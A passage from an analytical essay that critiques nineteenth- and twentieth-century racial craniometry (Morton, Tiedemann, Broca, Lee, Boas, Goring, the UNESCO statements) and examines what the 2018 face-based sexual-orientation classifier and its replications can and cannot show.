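| Group | Morton, 1839: mean in cubic inches | Tiedemann, 1837: mean in ounces of millet | Tiedemann, 1837: smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 87 (52) | 39.5 (208) | 27.8 to 57.5 |
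| Mongolian | 83 (10) | 38.1 (49) | 13.7 to 49.2 |
| Malay | 81 (18) | 37.5 (109) | 19.3 to 49.2 |
| Native American | 80 (147) | 39.0 (35) | 26.2 to 59.0 |
| African ("Ethiopian") | 78 (29) | 37.6 (88) | 25.0 to 54.3 |

Tiedemann's results reproduced only part of Morton's five-step racial scale, although Mitchell calls the two sets of results nearly equivalent. In both, Caucasians had the largest average and Africans were at or near the bottom. But Native Americans came fourth in Morton's order and second in Tiedemann's, and the gap between Caucasians and Africans was about 5% in Tiedemann's data, half of what Morton found.

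Morton based his argument on averages, which hid the overlap between groups, as Broca's did. A reader who sees only 87 and 78 may wrongly imagine two separate kinds of skull. Tiedemann's measurements show the overlap. His largest African skull held 54.3 ounces, while the average Caucasian skull held 39.5, and his highest reading of all came from a Native American.

Tiedemann relied on ranges, which hide differences in the average. Two groups can have widely overlapping ranges even when most members of one are larger than most members of the other. Ranges also depend on the smallest and largest skulls in each group. When Tiedemann increased his Mongolian sample from 20 skulls to 49 between 1836 and 1837, the smallest value fell from 25.0 ounces to 13.7, but the average hardly changed.

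A third way to summarise the data is to count the large skulls. Richards gives Tiedemann's counts from 1837, in which about 7% of African skulls, 23% of Caucasian and 21% of Malay held more than 42 ounces. On this measure the Malays are almost level with the Caucasians, although their average is the lowest of the five races. Carl Gustav Carus, a German anatomist who believed in permanent racial differences, chose a threshold of 40 ounces and got a more striking contrast, 11% for Africans and 45% for Caucasians. Tiedemann admitted that very large skulls were more common among Caucasians and Malays, but emphasised that most skulls of every race held between 32 and 42 ounces.

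Morton and Tiedemann each picked a summary that suited his conclusion, and neither explained why it was the right one. Publishing every skull's volume, as Tiedemann did and Morton eventually did, was a much better practice because it let critics try other summaries.

The two men also shared an assumption that none of these summaries could test. Tiedemann thought there was "undoubtedly a very close connexion" between brain size and mental power. His evidence was the large brains of Cuvier and Dupuytren, which Broca also cited, and the very small brains of people with severe intellectual disabilities. These extreme cases don't show that ordinary differences in brain size correspond to ordinary differences in ability. Tiedemann even conceded that if Africans' brains proved to be essentially different and closer to an orang-utan's, there would be reason to accept the claim of inferiority. His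 argument for equality was therefore a poor foundation for anyone's rights, because it depended on skull measurements.

The Inca skulls in Morton's own collection were a serious problem for the assumption that skull size indicated intelligence. They averaged only 73 cubic inches, well below his African average, yet the Incas had built roads, cities and an empire. Morton wrote that one would naturally expect people with such small heads to rank lowest in intelligence, and that their monuments contradicted this. George Combe, a Scottish phrenologist who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, suggested that the Peruvians had bound their infants' heads and pushed part of the brain out of reach of the measurements.

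Lewis and colleagues doubt that Morton equated skull volume with intelligence at all, while Richards thinks he broadly did, though with some caution after the Peruvian case. On either reading, Morton based his ranking of minds on travellers' reports and common opinion. *Crania Americana* describes Caucasians as having the highest intellectual endowments, Native Americans as slow to acquire knowledge and some Africans as the lowest grade of humanity. These descriptions took no account of schooling, and measuring skulls could neither confirm nor refute them.

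### Sex, stature and climate

The averages also did not account for other factors that affect head size, most obviously sex. The Scottish philosopher William Hamilton pointed out in 1850 that women's brains weigh about four troy ounces less than men's on average, so nobody can compare two nations' skulls without knowing how many came from women. Tiedemann quotes Scottish averages of 44 ounces for men and 40 for women, a difference of about 9%. If 70% of one group's skulls were male and only 30% of another's, sex alone would put their averages between 3 and 4% apart. That would account for most of the gap between Caucasians and Africans in Tiedemann's data and about a third of the gap in Morton's.

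Gould criticised Morton for ignoring the sex of his skulls. Lewis and colleagues agree that balanced samples would have given better averages, but they argue that Morton could not have used sex to tilt the results. He did not collect the skulls himself, and there is no sign that he excluded any because of their sex. He could also rarely tell a skull's sex with confidence. Anatomists judge sex largely by size, so comparing the sizes of "male" and "female" skulls would have been partly circular. This is a good answer to the charge of manipulation, but it makes the averages no more informative, because an unbalanced sample is misleading whether or not anyone unbalanced it on purpose.

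Morton also ignored stature. Tiedemann suggested that Africans had smaller heads partly because they were generally smaller than Europeans, though he admitted he lacked exact figures. Broca later rejected this explanation. Morton could not have tested it with his collection because he mostly had skulls without the rest of the skeleton.

Stature in turn varies with climate. In 1847 the German biologist Carl Bergmann observed that animals in cold regions tend to be larger than their relatives in warm ones, and explained that a large body loses heat more slowly for its mass. Lewis and colleagues cite later research in which climate accounts for much of the variation in human skull volume. Asher tested whether Morton and Tiedemann could have noticed the pattern in their own data. He averaged the skulls by degree of latitude regardless of race, so skulls from Mexico and Mumbai went into the same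 average. In both men's data, volume rose with latitude in the northern hemisphere. The typical skull was in the larger half of the range at 14 of Morton's 17 localities more than 45 degrees from the equator, but at only 36 of the 77 localities nearer the equator.

These results do not prove that climate caused the racial gaps. Most of the northern skulls outside the Americas came from Europeans and most of the tropical ones did not, so latitude and race are hard to separate. They are easiest to separate in the Americas, where Morton treated nearly everyone as one race across a vast range of climates, but Asher found no reliable trend there in either man's data. The southern hemisphere did not show the pattern either, though few skulls came from its high latitudes, which have little habitable land. Climate remains a plausible explanation that Morton never considered.

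The differences in skull size are real even if climate explains them, and they need not be entirely environmental. Asher found no significant difference between Morton's 37 European and 21 sub-Saharan African skulls, but a modern collection with 1,092 European and 631 sub-Saharan skulls does show one. If populations adapted to cold over many generations, part of the difference is inherited. Asher notes that brain volume correlates somewhat with test scores among individuals, but also that heavyweight wrestlers have larger brains on average than mathematicians. An inherited difference in head size that arose because large heads keep warm would be innate, but it would give no reason to rank anyone's mind.

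Even if Morton had measured every skull perfectly, his ranking would have been no better supported. He needed evidence that skull volume tracked ability across peoples, and samples that were alike in sex, stature and living conditions. Lewis and colleagues take the case as proof that sound methods can protect results from a biased researcher. This holds for the shot volumes but not for the conclusions Morton drew from them, because measuring with shot did not limit how he could interpret the volumes.

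### The skulls since 2018

Morton's collection has been at the University of Pennsylvania's museum since 1966 and, with later additions, contains more than 1,300 skulls. The museum took them off view in July 2020, and in 2021 its director expressed regret for the "unethical possession of human remains", as CBS News reported. According to Penn Museum's *Morton Cranial Collection*, a cemetery service in February 2024 commemorated nineteen Black Philadelphians whose skulls the museum had laid to rest. These skulls were the first from the collection to be buried, and WHYY's *Penn Museum has laid to rest 19 skulls* describes protests against the burial.

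Returns to Native American nations are also moving forward. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the museum was preparing to return an adolescent's skull to the Wabanaki confederation, which includes tribes in Maine. PolicyRisk's *Penn Museum Ready to Repatriate Native Female Remains* summarises a later federal notice that allowed the Mashantucket Pequot and Mohegan tribes to request a woman's remains starting July 22, 2026. The remains were taken from a site in Connecticut before 1835.

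Finding relatives of the Black Philadelphians is much harder. WHYY's *Penn Museum to repatriate skulls of Black Americans and slaves from Cuba* reports that only one, John Voorhees, is named in the records, because Morton noted their race but not who they were. Without names, anthropologists also have little hope of learning how these people lived, though they can still check the volume of a skull to within a few per cent.

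Some critics want research on the skulls to stop. An activist quoted by WHYY demanded that nobody use any data from them, whether Morton's or later researchers', because the people they came from had never consented. Monteiro, in *Open access violence*, argues that sharing such data online can continue the dehumanising work of the original collectors. A complete ban would have ruled out the studies by Lewis and Mitchell, which used the skulls or Morton's figures to test whether he was biased.

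## What discredited the racial rankings?

While most white scientists still accepted the racial rankings, Black writers attacked them and identified several faults that statisticians later measured. Between 1901 and 1913, studies of London academics, New York immigrants and English convicts tested assumptions the rankings depended on. The rankings still had scientific supporters in the 1930s, so historians disagree about whether evidence or politics did more to end them.

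### The early critics

Frederick Douglass, in *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered*, accused race scientists of choosing unrepresentative specimens. He gave this speech at an Ohio college in July 1854, three months after Nott and Gliddon published *Types of Mankind*. He said that anyone who set out to draw the two races would present "the highest type of the European, and the lowest type of the negro". He named eleven Black ministers, teachers and writers whose heads looked nothing like the pictures. He noticed the same bias in comparisons of intellect, which set unschooled Africans against orators such as Daniel Webster, who was exceptional even among white people. Douglass proposed showing the best Africans beside the best Europeans. That would have been fairer, but comparing hand-picked extremes can't show how the groups differ on average, which would require a random sample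 of each.

Douglass also suggested that slavery could have caused the differences that remained, since poverty seemed to have had a similar effect on white people in Ireland. He had spoken there to a crowd of more than five thousand poor people whose gait, build and expression reminded him of plantation slaves, while the educated Irish struck him as among the handsomest people in the world. He conceded that such cases proved "nothing positively" and only raised the question. He was less careful elsewhere, asserting that children inherit their intellect from their mothers. But his case for freedom did not depend on any of this. He argued that even if Africans had a separate origin, they had the same wants as other people and therefore the same rights, which was a safer position than Tiedemann's.

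Anténor Firmin, a Haitian lawyer and diplomat, joined the Paris anthropological society that Broca had founded. In eighteen months he wrote *De l'égalité des races humaines* (1885), a reply of some 660 pages to the French racial theorist Arthur de Gobineau, according to Theories of Race's *Anténor Firmin*. Firmin went through the anthropologists' own tables and objected that their measurements were inconsistent, so that a race's rank depended on which measurement one used. If skull volume, facial angle and the other measurements all reflected a single underlying rank, they should have roughly agreed. Broca had treated each awkward result as a fault in one measurement, but Firmin took the disagreements together as a reason to doubt that there was any rank to measure. The inconsistencies show only that the ranking lacked support, and cannot prove that the races are equal. Most scholars ignored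 or dismissed the book, and no English translation appeared until 2000, as Fluehr-Lobban recounts in *Anténor Firmin and Haiti's contribution to anthropology*.

In 1896 the insurance statistician Frederick Hoffman predicted that Black Americans would die out. *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, by the mathematician Kelly Miller, quotes his view that the cause lay in "race traits and tendencies" and not in the conditions of life. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois replied that white people in Germany, Naples and Budapest had higher death rates than Black Americans, yet nobody expected those white populations to disappear.

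Du Bois then collected better data. *The Sustaining Relevance of W.E.B. Du Bois to Health Disparities Research* (White, 2011) describes how he interviewed some 2,500 households in Philadelphia and compared death rates from 1884 to 1890 by neighbourhood. In the Sixth Ward, 49.77 of every 1,000 Black residents died each year, against 24.30 of every 1,000 white residents. In the Fourteenth Ward, where he thought the "best Negro families" lived, the rates were 20.08 and 20.18. The Black death rate was about two and a half times as high in the Sixth Ward as in the Fourteenth, a larger difference than the one between the races in either ward. An inherited weakness common to all Black people would not produce that pattern. However, healthier families may have been the ones who could afford to move to better wards, so the comparison does not show exactly how much housing mattered.

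Du Bois also looked for confounders in figures that suited him. In *The Health and Physique of the Negro American* (1906), he reported that Black death rates were lower in Northern cities than in Southern ones, with fewer than half as many deaths per 1,000 in Chicago as in Charleston. But he pointed out that the North had fewer Black children, and that young children died at very high rates, so part of the North's advantage was due to age. He also argued that race would almost vanish as a factor if one divided the population by social and economic condition. He cited poor white districts of New York and Chicago where tuberculosis killed more people than it did in some Black districts of the same cities. He had remarked in his earlier Philadelphia study that people once thought the Irish were doomed to tuberculosis too, but "that was when Irishmen were unpopular".

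### Skull capacity and ability

Broca had assumed that people with larger skulls had better minds. Alice Lee, who taught mathematics and physics at Bedford College in London, tested this on living people in a doctoral thesis, which the statistician Karl Pearson helped her to revise and publish. She could not measure their skull capacity by filling the skulls with seed, so she used collections of measured skulls to work out a formula for estimating it from the outside of the head. For a man, she subtracted 11 millimetres from the length, breadth and height of the head to allow for flesh, multiplied the three results together and then by 0.000337, and added 406. Pearson's head measured 191 by 150 by 135 millimetres, which gives about 1,452 cubic centimetres. On dry skulls, formulas of this kind were off by 3 or 4% on average.

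In *Data for the Problem of Evolution in Man* (1901), Lee and Pearson applied the formula to 35 anatomists whose head measurements a journal had published after a meeting in Dublin. The eighteen largest skulls averaged 1,601 cubic centimetres and the seventeen smallest 1,468. Splitting any ranked list in half produces a gap, but this one was larger than the 103 cubic centimetres between the Anglo-American and African-born skulls that Broca had used. Lee thought nobody would seriously claim that the men in the upper half were abler. Julius Kollmann, whom she considered one of the best living anthropologists, had the smallest skull. She also found no clear pattern between skull size and ability among 25 members of staff at University College London. When she sorted thirty Bedford students into clever, medium and dull, the grouping did not match their skull sizes at all.

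Lee concluded that there was "no marked correlation" between skull capacity and intellectual ability. The samples were small, though, and the anatomists had all succeeded in a demanding profession. A study limited to such people can miss a relationship that exists in the wider population. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903) reported on much larger groups. It compared Cambridge men who took honours degrees with those who took ordinary ones, and graded schoolboys' intelligence on a scale.

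| Characteristic | People studied | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Head length | about 1,000 Cambridge men | .09 |
| Head breadth | about 1,000 Cambridge men | .05 |
| Body weight | 1,011 Cambridge men | .05 |
| Stature | 1,011 Cambridge men | –.01 |
| Head height | 2,005 schoolboys | .02 |
| Athletic ability | 1,708 schoolboys | .21 |

Even head length accounts for less than 1% of the variation in degree results. Athletic ability predicted a boy's intelligence better than the height of his head did.

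A critic suggested that careless measurement had hidden the true relationship. Lee and colleagues answered that careless measurement would also have prevented the strong correlation between brothers' head sizes. This is a good defence of the head measurements but a weaker one of the intelligence ratings. Those ratings also agreed between brothers, but someone who knew one boy might have judged his brother accordingly. Asher's remark that brain volume correlates somewhat with test scores suggests that "no marked correlation" was a better summary than "no correlation" would have been.

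These studies tested measurement validity, meaning whether skull size tracked the trait that race scientists used it to represent. Lee and Pearson also found a fault in the evidence about great men's brains that Broca and Tiedemann had relied on. The "average" brains used for comparison came largely from hospital dissecting rooms, where many of the bodies were emaciated. Lee and Pearson added that English women's brains averaged 1,235 grams and French women's 1,142, and asked whether anyone would conclude that English women were cleverer.

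Renwick, in *Lee, Alice Elizabeth (1858–1939), statistician and eugenicist*, credits Lee with showing that skull size did not match the supposed hierarchy of races. Lee's published conclusion was more cautious: if skull capacity did not track ability among individuals, it was "quite conceivably" unrelated to racial ability too. She also warned that two observers measuring the same series of skulls could get averages up to 40 cubic centimetres apart, so a smaller difference between races measured by different observers meant nothing. One of her examiners, the Edinburgh anatomist Sir William Turner, ranked 28th among the 35 anatomists. Renwick relates that he resented his place and made unfounded accusations about the quality and originality of her thesis. Francis Galton, who disagreed with her findings according to Google Arts & Culture's *People of Science*, eventually settled the dispute,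 and Lee received her doctorate.

### The heads of immigrants' children

Anthropologists valued Retzius's cephalic index, the ratio of head width to length, because they thought it stayed stable over many generations. Franz Boas, a German-born anthropologist at Columbia University, tested this assumption for the United States Immigration Commission. His team measured nearly 18,000 immigrants and their children in New York, including Sicilians, Czechs, Poles, Scots and East European Jews. He compared European-born with American-born members of the same group, which kept ancestry roughly constant while the surroundings changed.

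In reports of 1910 to 1912, Boas found that Jewish children born in America had longer heads than those born in Europe, while American-born Sicilians had rounder ones. The average differences were about 2 to 3 millimetres, according to HealthDay's *Nature Not Nurture Determines Head Shape and Size*. A head 180 millimetres long and 150 wide has a cephalic index of 83.3, and making it 2 millimetres longer and 2 narrower would lower the index to 81.3. Boas went too far when he wrote that the two groups were approaching a uniform type in America, since most of the original difference remained.

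Boas published his raw data in 1928, so other researchers could check his work. Sparks (2001), in *Reassessment of Cranial Plasticity in Man*, concluded that the differences between parents and children were negligible compared with those between ethnic groups, and that inheritance had a substantial effect on the skull. Sparks and Richard Jantz published this argument in 2002, using about 8,000 of Boas's subjects. Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard (2003), in *Did Boas Get It Right or Wrong?*, analysed the same data and defended Boas's main conclusion that surroundings alter the shape of the head. They considered the two sets of results largely consistent, because Boas needed only to show that heads changed at all, while Sparks and Jantz asked how large the change was compared with the ethnic differences. The published evidence supports both conclusions, since head shape did change in a new country,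 but only slightly compared with the differences between ethnic groups.

Researchers still disagree about why head shape changed in the children of immigrants. Jewish heads became longer and Sicilian heads rounder, so a single influence such as better food is unlikely to explain both. Jantz and Logan (2010), in *Why does head form change in children of immigrants?*, tested whether Jewish parents had stopped cradling their infants in a way that affected the skull, and whether Sicilian children grew less well in America, both of which would be environmental causes. The study shows how controlling for ancestry can reveal an environmental effect, but it provides no evidence about intelligence.

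### Convicts and other men

In 1889 the Paris congress called for a careful comparison to test Lombroso's claim that criminals were a distinct physical type. No one published one until Charles Goring's *The English Convict* (1913). Goring and his colleagues measured about 3,000 convicts, and he compared different kinds of offender with one another and with soldiers, hospital patients and university students. This was replication in a useful sense, because he looked for Lombroso's result in new data, with a larger sample and better comparison groups.

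Charles Goring concluded that there was no physical criminal type. He wrote that a student's head measurements were a better guide to whether he attended an English or a Scottish university than to whether he would become a professor or a convict. Goring did find that most kinds of convict were an inch or two shorter and a few pounds lighter than other men in the same occupations. He also judged convicts less intelligent, but he relied on general impressions, which could easily have reflected what he expected of prisoners.

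Goring believed that an inherited deficiency of body and mind, rather than poverty, led men to prison, and he favoured discouraging people with such traits from having children. His comparison had discredited the idea of a criminal face, but the belief in innate criminality continued, now based on a different measurement.

### The UNESCO statements

After the Second World War, UNESCO asked scholars to summarize the scientific knowledge about race. The panel that wrote the first statement, in July 1950, was mostly social scientists, and the anthropologist Ashley Montagu did much of the drafting. The panel wrote that for practical social purposes race was "not so much a biological phenomenon as a social myth". It also said that the range of mental capacities was much the same in all groups, and that biology supported universal brotherhood because people were born with a drive to cooperate.

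Many physical anthropologists and geneticists thought UNESCO's first statement on race went beyond the evidence, so UNESCO convened a second panel drawn largely from those fields. Its 1951 statement kept race as a way of classifying people by physical traits and left out the earlier claim about cooperation. The panel agreed that available knowledge gave no reason to believe that groups differed in innate mental capacity, but said it was possible, though unproved, that some innate capacities were more common in one group than in another. It was certain that capacities varied at least as much within groups as between them, a point Richard Lewontin later made with figures for genetic variation.

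Both panels rejected the rankings, but they disagreed about whether to present equality as a finding or to say that nobody had demonstrated a difference. The 1951 wording took the second position and described the evidence better, because a failure to show a difference does not prove that none exists. It also put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed a difference, a burden Broca had avoided by calling the inequality obvious.

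UNESCO sent the second statement to other scientists and published their comments in 1952. Ronald Fisher, one of the most influential statisticians of the century, dissented because he believed that human groups differed profoundly in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development. He wanted this added to the statement.

### Evidence or politics

One explanation for the decline is that better evidence gradually made the rankings untenable. The case of Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, supports this. In 1923 Brigham used the US Army's intelligence tests to argue that northern Europeans were superior to other immigrants. He withdrew the claim in 1930, before Hitler came to power, because he had come to think the tests did not measure a single ability and could not fairly compare people who had grown up with different languages. Topinard's earlier retreat from racial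 ranking also fits this explanation.

But evidence often had little effect. The Immigration Commission that paid for Boas's study recommended restricting immigration anyway. In 1924, at least a decade after Lee, Boas and Goring had published their findings, Congress set quotas by national origin that favoured northern Europeans. Many who still believed in a hierarchy had moved from skulls to intelligence tests, so the findings about skulls no longer affected their argument.

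In *The Retreat of Scientific Racism* (1992), the historian Elazar Barkan argued that research alone cannot explain why British and American scientists changed their minds about race between the wars, because the findings allowed more than one reading. A fairly small number of scientists argued against racial hierarchy, and many of them were outsiders in their profession as Jews, women or people on the political left. Nazi persecution then made more of their colleagues willing to listen. The timing fits this account. Boas had sought a public declaration against Nazi race theory for years, and nearly 1,300 American scientists signed one in December 1938, a month after the November pogroms in Germany, although no new discovery about skulls or minds had appeared that autumn.

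Barkan's political account is more persuasive as an explanation of when scientists abandoned the rankings than of why the rankings were wrong. Revulsion at Nazism gave scientists a reason to speak, but they could not have written a credible statement if skull measurements had reliably predicted ability or if head form had never changed. Scientists also corrected the UNESCO statement when it was revised, even though most of them shared its politics.

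### The statisticians' eugenics

Several founders of the statistics that critics used against such claims were eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children. Galton, who introduced correlation in 1888, had rated Africans two grades below the English in ability in *Hereditary Genius* (1869), relying partly on travellers' impressions. Pearson developed the correlation methods that Lee used to test skull size and that Goring applied to convicts. In 1925 he and Margaret Moul reported that Jewish immigrant children in London were on average somewhat inferior to English children in body and mind, and used this to argue against immigration. Lee worked in Pearson's eugenics laboratory. She did not oppose his racial views and seems to have accepted his eugenics, as MacTutor's *Extracts from Alice Lee's papers* notes.

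Fisher supported eugenics throughout his career, but in 1936 he exposed a serious flaw in racial craniometry. Pearson had devised a "coefficient of racial likeness", which combined the differences between two groups of skulls into a single number. Fisher pointed out that the number depended on sample size, so measuring ten times as many skulls from the same two populations would raise it. The coefficient measured how confident one could be that two groups differed at all, but anthropologists were misreading it as the size of the difference.

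His objection was sound whatever he believed about race, and critics of racial hierarchy could use it too. The safeguards therefore came from several sources rather than a single moral or scientific correction. Douglass and Du Bois developed their objections while arguing for Black Americans' rights. Boas tested the stability of racial types in a study for a government that wanted to limit immigration, and Lee and Goring used methods from a school of statistics committed to eugenics.

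## Do high accuracy and successful replication show that a difference is innate?

A classifier can be accurate, and other researchers can confirm that it is, without anyone learning why the two groups' pictures differ. The best-known example is *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans* (2018), in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used photographs of people's faces to predict whether they were gay or straight. Their face-recognition network dates from 2015, and a newer one would probably score higher. But critics and supporters disagreed mainly about what the score meant, and several of them later collected evidence.

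### The classifier and its scores

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public profiles on a dating website. The users had identified themselves as gay or straight, and the study left out bisexual people. VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities, turned each cropped face into a long list of numbers. Wang and Kosinski then fitted one logistic regression for men and another for women. Each converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability.

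With one photograph per person, the published AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, though some summaries of the project give 0.74 for women. With five photographs per person, the scores rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges viewing the same pictures scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

These scores do not mean that the program could reliably pick out gay people in a crowd. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's online defence of the paper, last updated in 2022, gives an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay and 53 straight. A random draw of 100 would include only about seven gay men, so the program does much better than chance, but it would still be wrong about most of the men it selected.

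The two researchers said that they wanted to warn people about privacy, and that they had built no new tool but had only tested software of a kind that companies and governments already used. Kosinski told Simmons (2021), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that they waited two or three years to publish and went ahead only after finding press reports of startups that offered such predictions. Their warning depends only on there being a pattern that a program can use, because a government that wants to persecute gay men does not care whether the program relies on their jaws or their glasses. Kosinski and Wang make much the same point themselves. But the paper also offered an explanation of the pattern, and whether that explanation is right depends on why the program succeeded.

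### How small differences add up

A classifier can distinguish gay men from straight men with an AUC of 0.81 even if the two groups overlap almost completely on each individual feature, so that score doesn't show that they look very different.

Suppose a program takes k measurements from each photograph, such as the brightness of the forehead or the width of the smile. In both groups, each measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread, and the measurements vary independently. The groups' averages differ by d standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) on every measurement. The program then adds up each person's measurements, counting each in the direction more typical of the first group.

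Every measurement contributes d to the gap between the groups, so their average totals differ by k × d. The spread of the totals grows more slowly, because a person who is high on one measurement is often low on another. For independent measurements it grows only to √k. The average totals are therefore kd/√k, or d√k, standard deviations apart. If the groups are equally large, the best cut-off lies halfway between the averages, and

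accuracy = Φ(d√k / 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its average. The corresponding AUC is Φ(d√k / √2), with the √2 included because AUC compares two random people and both of their totals vary.

For a small difference of d = 0.2, the results are:

| Number of independent features | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 62% | 0.67 |
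| 39 | 73% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.92 |

A single feature is barely better than a coin toss, but about 39 of them would match Wang and Kosinski's score for men.

Real features are not independent. Someone who tips their head back changes the apparent size of their chin, nose and forehead, so the second and third measurements add less information than the first. If every pair of features has correlation r, the distance between the groups shrinks from d√k to d√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)). With r = 0.1, a hundred features give an accuracy of about 62% instead of 84%, and adding thousands more would hardly improve it. High accuracy therefore requires either some larger differences or many small ones that are fairly unrelated. Self-chosen photographs have plenty of these small, unrelated differences, because a person's glasses, lighting, haircut and smile can vary separately.

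The formula does not depend on what the features are. A difference of 0.2 in jaw width improves the score as much as a difference of 0.2 in picture brightness, so the score cannot show which difference the program detected.

### From a score to a hormone theory

Wang and Kosinski connected their result with the prenatal hormone theory of sexual orientation. According to this theory, male fetuses exposed to unusually low levels of certain male hormones, and female fetuses exposed to unusually high levels, are more likely to grow up attracted to their own sex. The same hormones affect the face, so the theory predicts that gay men will have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones.

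The composite faces in the study seemed to fit the prenatal hormone theory. Gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. A second model, trained to tell men from women, also rated the gay men's faces as more feminine. To address the suspicion that grooming explained these differences, Wang and Kosinski tested a model that was given only the outline of the face, and it reached an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. They argued that the outline of a face is hard to change.

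Andrews and colleagues point out that the preprint said the results gave "strong support" to the hormone theory, while the published version called them consistent with it. The published wording is accurate but uninformative, because a result can be consistent with several theories at once. It favours one of them only if it is less likely under the others. Kosinski and Wang later wrote that they had neither designed nor intended the study to explore the origins of sexual orientation, although their abstract said that the findings advanced understanding of those origins.

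In their note, they also argue that agreement with the theory supports the validity of the classifier, though it does not prove the theory. The paper had already used the classifier as evidence for the theory, so using the theory as evidence for the classifier adds little. The theory, as they apply it, is also hard to contradict. They count less eye make-up, higher necklines and baseball caps among lesbians as signs of gender atypicality, and therefore as consistent with the theory. If grooming and bone structure both count as evidence for a hormonal cause, finding that the classifier had relied entirely on grooming would not count against it. Broca similarly protected his racial ranking by keeping the measurements that agreed with it and finding reasons to drop the others.

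The "femininity" score is not a measure of hormones, because a model trained to separate men from women in dating photographs will learn make-up, hair and smiling along with bone structure. The score was also a weak predictor. Models of gender alone identified gay men with 57% accuracy and gay women with 58%, so most of the main classifier's success came from something else. Andrews and colleagues object instead that the femininity test was circular, since any boundary between gay and straight faces would guarantee that the gay faces deviated from the heterosexual norm. This objection goes too far, because gay men's faces could have differed from straight men's in a way that had nothing to do with women's faces, and the test might have shown that.

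Sexual orientation may still have a biological basis. Andrews and colleagues cite a study from the 1990s in which 52% of gay men's identical twins were also gay, compared with 22% of fraternal twins and 11% of genetically unrelated brothers. They argue from these figures that conditions in the womb cannot be the only cause, since identical twins share a womb and often differ in orientation. The figures do suggest that inheritance plays some part, but this evidence comes from comparing relatives and does not depend on face classifiers.

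### Rerunning the code and repeating the study

People use the word "replication" for several checks. Rerunning the original code on the original data shows whether they produce the published numbers. Repeating the study on new data of the same kind shows whether the pattern recurs. Neither check is designed to find the cause of the pattern. To do that, researchers have to look for a result that one explanation predicts and a rival explanation does not.

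*Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports that an anonymous team could not reproduce Wang and Kosinski's results using the data and code the two researchers had shared. The team shuffled the order of the records, applied the paper's procedure for selecting photographs and trained the models again. Every AUC was below 0.57. Across five million reshuffles of an earlier version of the data, the procedure always kept between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, but Wang and Kosinski's paper reports 3,947.

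Nobody has explained this serious discrepancy. Wang and Kosinski had added a little random noise to the shared data to protect people's identities, and warned that results might differ minimally from the published ones, but a fall from 0.81 to 0.57 is much larger than that. However, a reshuffling error that separated faces from their labels would also bring the score close to chance. Gelman wrote that the team seemed careful, but he had not run the code himself and did not think the team's explanation for the odd counts was the only possible one. Someone with the original photographs would have to settle the matter.

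The replications on new data were more successful. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, used 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from dating websites, not restricted to one race or country. Leuner rebuilt the network model and a model of facial shape, which used only the distances between 83 points on the face. Leuner also added a third model, which used each face blurred into a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. This grid is too coarse to show the outline of a nose or jaw, but it still shows roughly where the hair, skin and background are.

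| Model | Men, one photo | Men, three photos | Women, one photo | Women, three photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 study, network | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Replication, network | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Replication, facial shape | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Replication, blurred image | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Despite the problems with the shared data, programs can distinguish dating photographs of gay and straight people better than chance, and Kosinski and Wang reasonably list the thesis as a successful replication. But the details that mattered for the hormone theory did not recur. In the original study, the outline of the face predicted orientation at least as well as any other part, which was the main reason to think the program had found bone structure. In Leuner's data, the outline was among the least useful parts and the eyes were the most useful. The original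 models also did better with men, while the new ones did better with women. The two samples differed in age and ethnicity, and some of the straight women in the new one were transgender, so identical results were unlikely. Still, if prenatal hormones shaped the jaw strongly enough to drive the first classifier, the jaw should have been more useful to the second.

With a single photograph, the blurred images did as well as facial shape, which shows that a score of this size is possible with hardly any anatomy. It does not show that the two models used the same information, or that shape contributed nothing. The blurred images also weaken the argument that accuracy rises with more photographs per person because the program gets a better view of a fixed face. For women, the blurred model improved by as much as the shape model when it had three photographs, from 0.72 to 0.82. Habits also persist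 from one picture to the next, and someone who likes bright, sunny portraits will usually post several.

Leuner's sample had a problem that the original study's did not. About 90% of the gay men's photographs he downloaded, and 93% of the gay women's, came from websites only for gay users, while every straight person's photograph came from a general site. He then chose pictures at random within each category, so the final set probably had a similar mix. The models may therefore have learned to recognise the website. Leuner mentions that sites may compress images differently. Most traces of compression would disappear in a five-by-five grid, but people may also post different kinds of pictures on different sites. Using only the general site would have avoided this problem, but that site had too few gay users.

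Dawei Wang (2022), who is not the Wang of the original paper, tested the background directly in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*. Wang gradually masked dating photographs until only a thin border of background remained around each missing face, and a classifier still did significantly better than chance. Another classifier, given only three numbers for the brightness of each picture's red, green and blue, also did significantly better than chance. In the thesis, a similar model given a single coloured square barely beat chance, so the colour signal may be small.

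Kosinski and Wang argued that their classifier did not use the background, and published heatmaps in which the important areas were on the face. This could be true even if the background contained useful cues, because a program may not use a cue if it has better ones. But the heatmaps show only which areas affected the classifier's predictions. A cheek can affect them because of its bone structure, make-up or lighting.

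### Glasses, beards and camera angles

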